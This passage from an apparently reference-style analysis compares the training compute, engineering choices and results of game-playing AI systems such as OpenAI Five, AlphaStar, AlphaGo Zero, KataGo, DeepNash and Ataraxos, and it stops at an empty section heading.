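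OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, which a team only as strong as OG would do a quarter of the time, but it had also won its previous ten games against professional teams. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game, the rate is 99.0%. These results are good evidence of superhuman play under the restricted rules, but they don't show how much compute and engineering effort it would take to play with all 117 heroes.

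### From one player to five

OpenAI had already built a bot for one-against-one Dota 2. The timeline in its *More on Dota 2* (2017) begins with a simple training exercise in March 2017. The bot beat a weak human tester in early June. In August it won 10–0 against Arteezy, a top professional, and 2–0 against Dendi, a former world champion. The full team game took until April 2019.

The table compares the training set-ups of the 1v1 bot and the first public version of OpenAI Five.

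| | 1v1 bot, 2017 | OpenAI Five, June 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players per side | 1 | 5 |
| Data received at each step | 3.3 kB | 36.8 kB |
| Decisions per second of play, all players | 20 | 75 |
| Processor cores | 60,000 | 128,000 |
| Play produced per day | 300 years | 180 years |

Generating a second of play took roughly 3.6 times as much core time in the team game as in 1v1. This ratio doesn't show how many more seconds of play the team agents needed for training. OpenAI's account of the 1v1 bot doesn't include a figure for its training compute.

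Even with that figure, we couldn't attribute the difference in resources to team size. Both sides in the 1v1 matches played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and the bot could play no other kind of game, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*. OpenAI also trained the opening manoeuvre separately and supplied a list of possible item purchases. The team game added more heroes and a much larger part of the map. OpenAI's methods also improved between the two projects, which would have reduced the resources needed. The comparison therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the resources needed to add teammates.

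The two bots also reached different standards. At a public event, players beat the 1v1 bot with three kinds of trick, including luring a crowd of computer-controlled units away until the bot's tower fell. Preventing such tricks might have required much more training.

Developers can avoid the largest increases in compute for a team game by controlling each player separately. OpenAI Five ran five copies of the same network, one for each hero, instead of one controller with 8,000⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) joint actions, so the compute per step grew only about fivefold. Dota 2 teammates automatically share what they can see, so the copies received almost the same information, and the network design let them exchange some of the rest.

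The agents still had to work out which teammate deserved credit for a success. OpenAI controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ, which mixes each hero's own reward with the team average:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. At τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 10 points. At τ = 1, every hero gets 2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero gets 7.6 and each of the others gets 0.6.

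Sharing rewards fully matches the team's goal, but it also rewards heroes for things they had nothing to do with. Berner and colleagues found that no sharing worked best at the very start of training, but τ = 0.5 soon did better. They expected full sharing to be best later, and raised τ gradually in both long runs.

This is evidence that teams make learning noisier, but it doesn't measure how much more training each extra player requires. Berner and colleagues ran controlled experiments on batch size, old and reused data, reward sharing and the number of available heroes, but not on team size. To measure the effect of team size, a developer would need to train teams of one, two and more players with the same heroes, rules and network, and count the steps each size needs to reach a similar standard.

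### Larger hero pools and Honor of Kings

The evidence on the number of heroes is better. Berner and colleagues compared early training with different hero pools and found that an agent training with 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of one with 17. It therefore needed about 25% more training, even though the number of possible match-ups between two teams was about 85 million times larger, at 4 × 10¹⁴ rather than 4.9 million. Counting match-ups greatly exaggerates the extra training needed, as counting positions does for board games.

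OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, hoping to use them against the champions. Going from 5 heroes to 18 slowed training little, but the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and were improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI suggested that the network might have been too small, or that the new heroes might have needed better-matched opponents or more training.

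The two results may be compatible. The comparison with 80 heroes covered only early training, and its test games used five heroes. It measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning to play those five, not how long it would take to learn to play all 80 well. Basic skills such as moving and choosing fights probably carry over from one hero to another, while expert play depends more on each hero's special abilities. I would not use the 25% figure to forecast the training needed for professional-level play with more heroes.

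Tencent took another approach to expanding the hero pool in Honor of Kings, a game similar to Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-against-one agent that beat top professionals. Like OpenAI, Tencent handled the parts of each action separately and filtered out invalid choices. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a five-against-five system that could play 40 heroes and also beat top human players.

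*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the curriculum used to train the 40-hero system. Its developers first trained specialist networks on fixed line-ups, using data from human games to make the two teams evenly matched. They then used distillation, training a single network to reproduce the specialists' choices. That network was trained through further self-play with random line-ups.

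The curriculum reduces how much an agent has to learn at once, but the developer has to train several specialists and then combine them. A larger hero pool therefore requires more training runs as well as longer ones. The curriculum is most likely to help when skill with one line-up carries over to others.

More heroes also make it harder to choose a team before the match. With 17 heroes, OpenAI could calculate the agent's expected win rate for all 4.9 million match-ups in advance. With 40 heroes, there are about 200 billion match-ups if no hero can appear twice. Tencent's system instead used neural networks and tree search to choose its heroes.

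Tencent's move from one player to five, like OpenAI's, does not isolate the effect of team size. The 2020 system also had more heroes, a new curriculum and other changes to the training method, so the four extra teammates would not account for all of the difference in compute and engineering effort. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) provides a one-against-one version of the game with over 20 heroes, which lets researchers vary the heroes and opponents without changing the size of the team.

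### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is difficult for different reasons, even with one player on each side. Players build a base, gather resources and control armies that can grow to hundreds of units. They choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

DeepMind's AlphaStar handles these possibilities by choosing the parts of an action in sequence, such as what to do, which units to use and where to send them. Discovering a good strategy is harder. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

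Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore started with imitation, training networks to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded human games and then in 16,000 games won by very strong players. During the later self-play stage, they penalised agents for moving too far from human play and sometimes rewarded them for following a building plan taken from a human game.

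Strategies in StarCraft can also beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent in ordinary self-play can keep switching to whatever beats its latest version without getting stronger overall. DeepMind's solution was a league of 12 agents that trained at the same time:

- Three main agents, one for each race, had to beat the whole league, including older versions of its members. They played most often against opponents they found difficult.
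- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that the league as a whole could not handle.

In a simplified version of how the main agents chose opponents, an agent picks each opponent in proportion to how often it loses to that opponent. If it loses to A half the time, to B 10% of the time and never to C, it plays five-sixths of its games against A and the rest against B. Choosing equally among all past opponents would waste a third of its games on C.

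Only the three main agents played in the final tests against humans, so three-quarters of the league's training hardware went to finding weaknesses. In a simplified experiment with one race and one map, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 Elo on their own, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues also tried ordinary self-play alone. It reached 1,519 but left the agent more likely to lose to its own past versions, so the average rating alone understates the value of varied opponents.

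Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, or about 16,900 chip-days in total. Each agent also needed the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each to run 16,000 matches at a time. The learning machines processed about 50,000 steps a second per agent and used each step twice, so the league trained on roughly 10¹² different steps. This is close to the number in Rerun, but the two games and their networks are too different to infer a general rule from the similarity.

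DeepMind tested the main agents under anonymous accounts on the game's official online ladder.

| Stage | Days in the league | Average position among ranked human players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 0 | Top 16% |
| Midpoint | 27 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 | Top 0.15% |

The final agents for all three races reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the ladder. This is expert level but not superhuman as this reference defines it, because the agents were not tested in a series of matches against the best players. Each final agent played only 30 more games after the midpoint test, and opponents could not study its weaknesses over repeated games because the accounts were anonymous.

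Covering StarCraft II's three races took more hardware than covering three heroes would in OpenAI Five, which used one network for its whole hero pool. DeepMind trained a separate main agent and set of exploiters for each race, so covering all three took three times the hardware of covering one.

### The dispute over speed and camera view

Earlier StarCraft programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions a minute or see the whole map at once. Critics of AlphaStar similarly objected that it could win through speed and precision without a better strategy. This matters for forecasting because an agent with an easier interface may need less training to reach a given rank.

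DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the Grandmaster version with a preliminary one that challenged two top professionals in January. Each preliminary agent trained for 14 days on 16 chips, according to a DeepMind account quoted by bit-tech. By October, DeepMind was using about six times as many chip-days per agent, but the agents now played the full game under conditions approved by a professional player, so the increase doesn't reflect only the compute needed for stronger play.

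The final version of AlphaStar could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 a minute. It had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. It acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later. Vinyals and colleagues report that its peak action rates were well below those of human players.

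AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select units anywhere on the map and aim more accurately than a person at places outside the camera view. Limiting the number of actions also doesn't limit their precision, and a program can switch between tasks without wasted clicks. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's actions are hard to compare with human ones and that no standard of fairness is universally accepted. They cite a professional player's view that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities.

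In AlphaStar's experiments, the interface affected playing strength. Agents trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in elite opponent 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it. Tighter limits on the action rate made agents much weaker. Looser limits also made them weaker, possibly because the agents spent more of their training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. These results don't show whether AlphaStar's action limit was fair to its human opponents.

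OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250, and saw all the available information at once without moving a camera. The compute and engineering effort these two projects needed to reach expert play therefore depended on the interface as well as the game. A developer who sets stricter camera limits or a lower action limit should expect to need more training to reach the same rank, but neither project measured how much more.

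## Compute across landmark game systems

Comparing many systems that play different games is another way to look for a pattern, since single projects can't isolate the extra resources that a longer game or another teammate requires. The table lists 13 well-known systems, from a 1992 backgammon program to 2022 agents that mastered Stratego and a racing game.

Most of the compute figures are estimates from a table by Epoch AI. Only OpenAI stated its own compute figures. We use an older estimate for AlphaGo Zero and our own count for AlphaZero, for reasons given below. FTW ("For The Win") plays Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III Arena. In Stratego, players can't see which enemy piece is which.

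| System and game | Steps per game | Actions per step | Players | Hidden information | Training compute (FLOP) | Experience | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-Gammon, backgammon (1992) | 55 | 250 | 2 | No | 1.8 × 10¹³, estimated | 1.5 million games | One point behind a former world champion after 40 games |
| DQN, Atari (2013) | Hundreds to thousands | 4–18 | 1 | Mostly no | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ per game, estimated | 10 million frames per game | Beat an expert player on 3 of 7 games |
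| AlphaGo Lee, Go (2016) | 211 | 250 | 2 | No | 1.9 × 10²¹, estimated | 160,000 human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Libratus, two-player poker (2017) | A few | Up to 20,000 bet sizes | 2 | Yes | 5.5 × 10²⁰, estimated | Not stated in games | Beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (2017) | 211 | 250 | 2 | No | 1.6 × 10²³, estimated | 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, 89–11 |
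| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 70 | 35 | 2 | No | 7 × 10²¹, our count | 44 million games | Beat the program Stockfish 28–0, with 72 draws |
| FTW, Capture the Flag (2018) | 4,500 | 540 | 2 against 2 | Yes | 3.5 × 10¹⁹, estimated | 450,000 games | Rated above strong amateurs |
| Pluribus, six-player poker (2019) | A few | Up to 10,000 bet sizes | 6 | Yes | 6.6 × 10¹⁶, estimated | Not stated in games | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
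| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2019) | Thousands | 10²⁶ | 2 | Yes | 1.1 × 10²³, estimated | 10¹² steps | Top 0.15% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | 20,000 | 8,000–80,000 | 5 against 5 | Yes | 6.7 × 10²², stated | 45,000 years | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| Agent57, Atari (2020) | Up to 27,000 | 18 | 1 | Mostly no | Not published | Nearly 80 billion frames on the slowest game | Beat a games tester's scores on all 57 games |
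| DeepNash, Stratego (2022) | 380 | 20 | 2 | Yes | Not published | 5.5 billion games | Won 84% of 50 online games against experts |
| Gran Turismo Sophy, racing (2022) | Thousands | Continuous steering and speed | 4 against 4 | Little | Not published | Over 45,000 hours of driving | Beat four top drivers 104–52 on points |

### Two ways to estimate compute

Outsiders can estimate a system's compute by counting its operations or by multiplying its hardware by its running time.

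OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates the compute used to train DQN, the first deep learning agent to play Atari games from screen images. One forward pass uses about 2.5 million connections, or 5 million FLOP. DQN made 5 million updates with 32 examples each, and counting three forward passes per example gives a total of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is slightly higher, probably because DQN takes the last four screen images as input and OpenAI's count assumes three.

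The only practical way to estimate AlphaStar's training compute is from its hardware. Its league of 12 agents, each using 32 TPUs for 44 days, used about 1.46 billion TPU-seconds. In a comment on his post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), alexlyzhov multiplied this by a rated speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed utilization of 33%, which gives 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's figure.

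The rated speed is for a four-chip board, so if DeepMind's "32 TPUs" meant single chips, the estimate would fall to about 5 × 10²². The 33% figure is also a guess, though a reasonable one. OpenAI assumed the same for most GPUs, and in the five cases where it shows both methods, the results differ by at most about 50%. However, none of those five systems played games, and games add a much larger source of error.

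### Why AlphaGo Zero has two figures

Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of about 250. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI report, named AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still counted two models from 2017 above that level in October 2024. A newer table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

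We can find the likely reason by counting operations. AlphaGo Zero's larger network has 80 main layers. Each layer computes 256 values at each of the board's 361 points, and each value depends on 256 inputs at each of nine neighbouring points. That makes 213 million connections per layer. At two FLOP per connection, a forward pass through all 80 layers takes 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Counting each position as three forward passes, the total is 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which matches the newer figure.

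So the newer figure, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, seems to cover only learning and not the practice games. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games and searched 1,600 positions before each move. At 211 moves per game, playing took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 500 times as much as learning. Carey's figure is about half of this, perhaps because many games ended early when one side resigned. We use Carey's figure in the table because it is still much closer to the total training compute than the newer one.

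Epoch AI's figure for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, probably also leaves out self-play, because learning alone took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in Go by the same method. For chess, we estimate that self-play took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, multiplying 44 million games by 70 moves per game, 800 searched positions per move and 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per forward pass. Anyone using a compute figure from a database to plan a search-based agent should first check whether it includes self-play.

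### Whether harder games took more compute

If compute rose steadily with difficulty, ranking the systems by game length or number of actions would give roughly the same order as ranking them by compute. A rank correlation measures this agreement and is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table below gives correlations for the ten systems with a compute figure. We ranked the length of DQN's Atari games between those of Go and StarCraft II.

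| Ranked by | Correlation with compute, self-play included | Correlation using Epoch AI's newer figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps per game | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Actions per step | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Publication date | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Harder games tended to take more compute, but publication date predicts compute at least as well as either measure of difficulty. The result for actions depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the only two systems whose figures differ between the columns.

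Ten systems are too few to establish much. Even if they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.37 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. A formula that also included players, hidden information and date would have six adjustable numbers to fit ten data points, so it would probably fit well even if none of these features had any effect.

Some pairs of systems do fit the expected pattern. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot at 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and OpenAI Five used about 110 times as much for the team game. Others are clear exceptions:

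- Pluribus played poker against five opponents and Libratus against one, but Pluribus used about 8,000 times less compute.
- AlphaGo Zero used more than twice as much compute as OpenAI Five, although Go has no hidden information or teammates and its games are about 100 times shorter.
- FTW handled teams, hidden information and games of 4,500 steps with about 2,000 times less compute than OpenAI Five, though it had to beat much weaker humans.

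Stratego might have been the best test of whether game-tree size affects the compute needed. A common estimate puts its game tree at 10⁵³⁵, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ for Go. But the table has no compute figure for DeepNash, the Stratego system.

### One method on three board games

AlphaZero offers a fairer comparison because DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go and searched the same number of positions per move. In 2017, DeepMind reported when each agent overtook a strong existing program.

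| Game | Program overtaken | Training time | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 110,000 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 |

By Plaat's counts, shogi has more positions and more legal moves than chess, and its games are longer, but AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program in less than half the time it needed to overtake the leading chess program. Go took the most time of the three, partly because each forward pass covers a larger board, though it took fewer training updates than chess.

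This is probably because the three programs were not equally strong for their games. Decades of work had gone into chess programs, and Stockfish may have been much closer to perfect play than Elmo. AlphaGo Lee was already more than a year old. The comparison holds the algorithm fixed but not the opponents' standard of play, so I don't think it can show that shogi is easier to learn than chess. It does show that the number of possible moves and positions doesn't predict when an agent will surpass a particular opponent.

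### Where each project stopped

Developers often continue training long after an agent reaches expert level, so the final compute figure can be far higher than expert play required. According to Carey, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. This smaller version had half as many network layers as the final one, which played 29 million games. Overtaking the earlier program therefore took about a twenty-third of the final version's compute, or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is about the same as AlphaZero used for chess.

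The two runs also differed greatly in price. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the smaller run's hardware from the number of games it played. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games in three days at about 0.4 seconds per move, which at 211 moves per game requires 1,595 machines running at once. Each machine had four TPUs, so at the public price of $6.50 per TPU-hour the run would have cost about $3.0 million. Carey puts the larger run at $35 million at public prices. He guesses that Google's own cost was about a tenth of that, and that the whole project cost $3 million to $10 million.

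On Atari, a stricter target required far more practice. DQN beat an expert on three of seven games with 10 million frames of practice on each. Agent57 had to pass the human score on all 57 games, including some where rewards are rare or arrive late. Its slowest game took nearly 8,000 times as many frames, or almost 80 billion. Training on that many frames was possible partly because game programs had become faster to run in bulk. NVIDIA's *Doing more with more*, a set of slides from 2019, lists 230 frames a second for the original DQN and 50,000 for a later agent called Ape-X. Running 80 billion frames would take 11 years at DQN's speed and 19 days at Ape-X's.

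### Methods, budgets and missing failures

The ten compute figures also reflect different methods. Libratus and Pluribus relied on large tables of strategies instead of neural networks, so their FLOP counts aren't closely comparable with the others. A more general method can also require more compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.7 × 10²² FLOP for Student of Games, a 2021 DeepMind system that used one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. That is about five times our figure for AlphaZero's chess run, but Student of Games was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

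Budgets may explain some of the apparent link between compute and difficulty. A company that expects a game to be hard is likely to set aside more hardware for it, and then has little reason to use only the minimum needed. Published compute would then partly reflect how hard the developers expected the game to be.

Failed projects are mostly missing from the data. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets a criterion such as state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. An agent that used 10¹⁹ FLOP on a difficult game and never got past amateur level would probably meet none of these, and its developers might not publish it. One exception in the table is NeuroChess, a 1994 program that trained with 8.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP and lost most of its games against GNU Chess.

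If low-compute failures on hard games go unreported, compute will look more closely tied to difficulty than it is. High-compute failures may go unreported too, in which case the published results also understate what some games require. To find out how much compute a game needs, a developer would have to know which amounts were too small as well as which were large enough.

### The trend in the largest runs

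The publication date predicts compute so well partly because compute was growing quickly across all large AI systems. OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012. The newest systems on its chart included the one-on-one Dota 2 bot, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

Compute increased by a factor of about 320,000 from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. Ending the series with Google's translation system of September 2016 instead gives a similar doubling time of 3.5 months, so the trend is not due to the game systems alone. However, OpenAI's figure for the translation system includes a guessed multiplier of about 32 for extra training data. Without it, the doubling time would be about 5.5 months.

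Epoch AI's larger dataset later gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 2.4 million, while doubling every 5.7 months multiplies it by about 6,000. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues used a similar rate of four times a year, which is a doubling every six months.

Rahman and colleagues found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that language models took more than two years to catch up. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the 3.4-month doubling trend had continued, the largest training run by then would have used nearly 600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

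Since then, language models have come to use far more compute than game systems. The table compares some of the largest game systems with language models, using Epoch AI's figures for everything except AlphaGo Zero.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 0.4 |
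| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| Student of Games | 2021 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 130 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 |

The training compute of game-playing systems stopped growing after 2017, at least among those with published figures. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model above 10²³ FLOP, although Epoch AI's newer estimate for AlphaStar is just over that threshold. Developers spent their largest budgets on language models, which attracted much more commercial interest, so the lack of growth doesn't mean that the remaining games needed less compute.

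The compute used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 3,100 runs the size of AlphaGo Zero's, or 38,000 runs the size of OpenAI's Rerun. A company with that much hardware could therefore attempt a game that needs 1,000 times as much compute as any in the table, if the game program could produce practice games fast enough.

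## Repeating a result for less: Go, Stratego and poker

Comparing several projects on the same game holds the game's difficulty fixed, so any fall in cost must come from better methods, better code, cheaper chips or a lower target.

### Go from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

Facebook was one of the first to repeat DeepMind's results in Go, with ELF OpenGo, an open-source copy of the method behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo followed soon after. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street describes it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

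| System | Hardware | Time | Total | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller run | About 6,400 TPUs, estimated | 3 days | 52 TPU-years | Overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years | Overtook the same program |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years | Beat professionals 20–0 |
| KataGo | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | Won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo |

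The AlphaZero figure is Wu's. The 1.5 million TPU-hours quoted earlier for the same program would be 171 TPU-years, four times as much.

Repeating a result doesn't always take less compute. When Facebook's team built ELF OpenGo, they knew that the goal was reachable and had DeepMind's description of the method, but they still used roughly as many chip-years as AlphaZero. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

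KataGo scored 60% against ELF OpenGo when both programs searched 1,600 positions per move, which puts it about 70 Elo ahead. It also won when both had the same time per move. The evidence that KataGo is superhuman is mostly indirect, because it comes from ELF OpenGo's record against professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that beat KataGo after being trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses. The small amount of compute needed to reach superhuman play against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't include whatever is needed to defend against such attacks.

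Wu also compared KataGo with Leela Zero, whose volunteers donated GPU time over several years. KataGo needed about a tenth of the computation to reach the same strength. The comparison is rough because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run, and Wu didn't count the computation used to generate some training data that Leela Zero borrowed from ELF OpenGo.

A developer who wants only expert play needs far less compute. Wu reports that several people have used his code to train from random play to strong or top amateur level in a few days on a single GPU. Anyone who needs a strong Go program can skip training, because Wu published KataGo's trained networks and, as Plaat notes, Tencent published one for its program PhoenixGo.

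### What made KataGo cheaper

ELF OpenGo and KataGo both trained on V100s, so none of the fiftyfold saving came from using different chips. To find the sources of the saving, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one improvement removed at a time. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach the same rating without each improvement.

| Improvement | What it does | Extra training without it |
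| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point on the board and the final score | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | Each part of the network's board map receives a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives facts such as which stones are easy to capture | 1.55× |
| Varied search | Most moves in practice games get a short search | 1.37× |
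| Reply prediction | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration and pruning | The search tries unlikely moves, but the network doesn't learn to copy the bad ones | 1.25× |

The largest gain comes from giving the network more information about each result. Unlike a loss alone, an ownership map shows which of the board's 361 points the network misjudged, so the network needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

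Varied search addresses a conflict in training the network. Learning to judge positions takes many finished games, because each game has only one result, while learning to choose moves takes careful searches. At first, KataGo searched 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. For the same computation, it could therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 on every move. The network trained only on the moves with a full search, and it got about two-thirds as many of these as it would have if every move had been fully searched.

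Multiplying the six factors gives 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that some improvements help more later in training, which the two-day tests were too short to measure. Two other differences could explain part of the gap. KataGo began with a small network that took about 1/24 as much computation per position as its final one, and it switched to the full-size network only after 7.5 days. ELF OpenGo searched 1,600 positions on every practice move, while KataGo averaged no more than about 400.

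The two improvements that depend on Go's rules and scoring contribute a factor of 2.6, and the four more general ones contribute a factor of 3.6. Even the general ones may help less in another game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the best split between finishing more games and searching more positions can differ between Go and chess.

### DeepNash and the cost of Stratego

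In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker programs relied on search methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so these methods weren't practical for Stratego.

DeepMind (2022) therefore built DeepNash to play without search. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that DeepNash learned in rounds, each with a penalty that kept it close to a reference policy. Once its play settled, the training process used the result to set up the next round.

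DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and DeepMind reported that it ranked in the all-time top three there. The abstract of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as human expert level.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this record overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

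Their own program, Ataraxos, has a much stronger record. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to study it, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, calls this level "vastly superhuman". *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

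| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days | |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million–$4.5 million | Under $8,000 | About 375–560× |
| Practice games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34× |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion | 100–200× |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) | |

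The cost of training DeepNash is uncertain because its training time comes from one developer's memory. DeepNash has also never played the program built by Sokota and colleagues. When they asked for a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### How Ataraxos learns and searches

In Stratego, as in StarCraft II, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without making the agent stronger. Ataraxos avoids this by penalizing the policy for moving too far from random play and limiting how much it can change in each update.

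The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. The weight of the penalty on moves is 0.05 / n^0.3, where n is the number of training rounds completed, so it falls by a factor of about 24 over the run's roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, stays at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then falls by a factor of 20. When the developers reduced the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play became predictable and it had trouble learning more.

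One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. The move network trains on at most a quarter of the moves in each batch of practice games, those that turned out much better or worse than it had predicted. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The agent also learned more from each game, though Sokota and colleagues don't know why.

A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, which makes search possible. If Ataraxos has 20 legal moves, it generates about 50 plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces and tries each move against each arrangement. The move network then plays both sides for another 39 moves and estimates the value of each resulting position. Ataraxos averages these estimates for each original move and shifts its probabilities towards the better moves, but not too far from the move network's original probabilities.

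Ataraxos's search takes about 1.26 seconds per move and adds roughly 120 Elo. If the search can depart from the move network's policy without restriction, the agent plays about 360 Elo worse than with no search at all. Training the network that guesses the hidden pieces took an eighth of the total GPU-hours. Search therefore explains part of Ataraxos's strength, but most of the fall in cost came from cheaper self-play.

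### Method, simulator and chips

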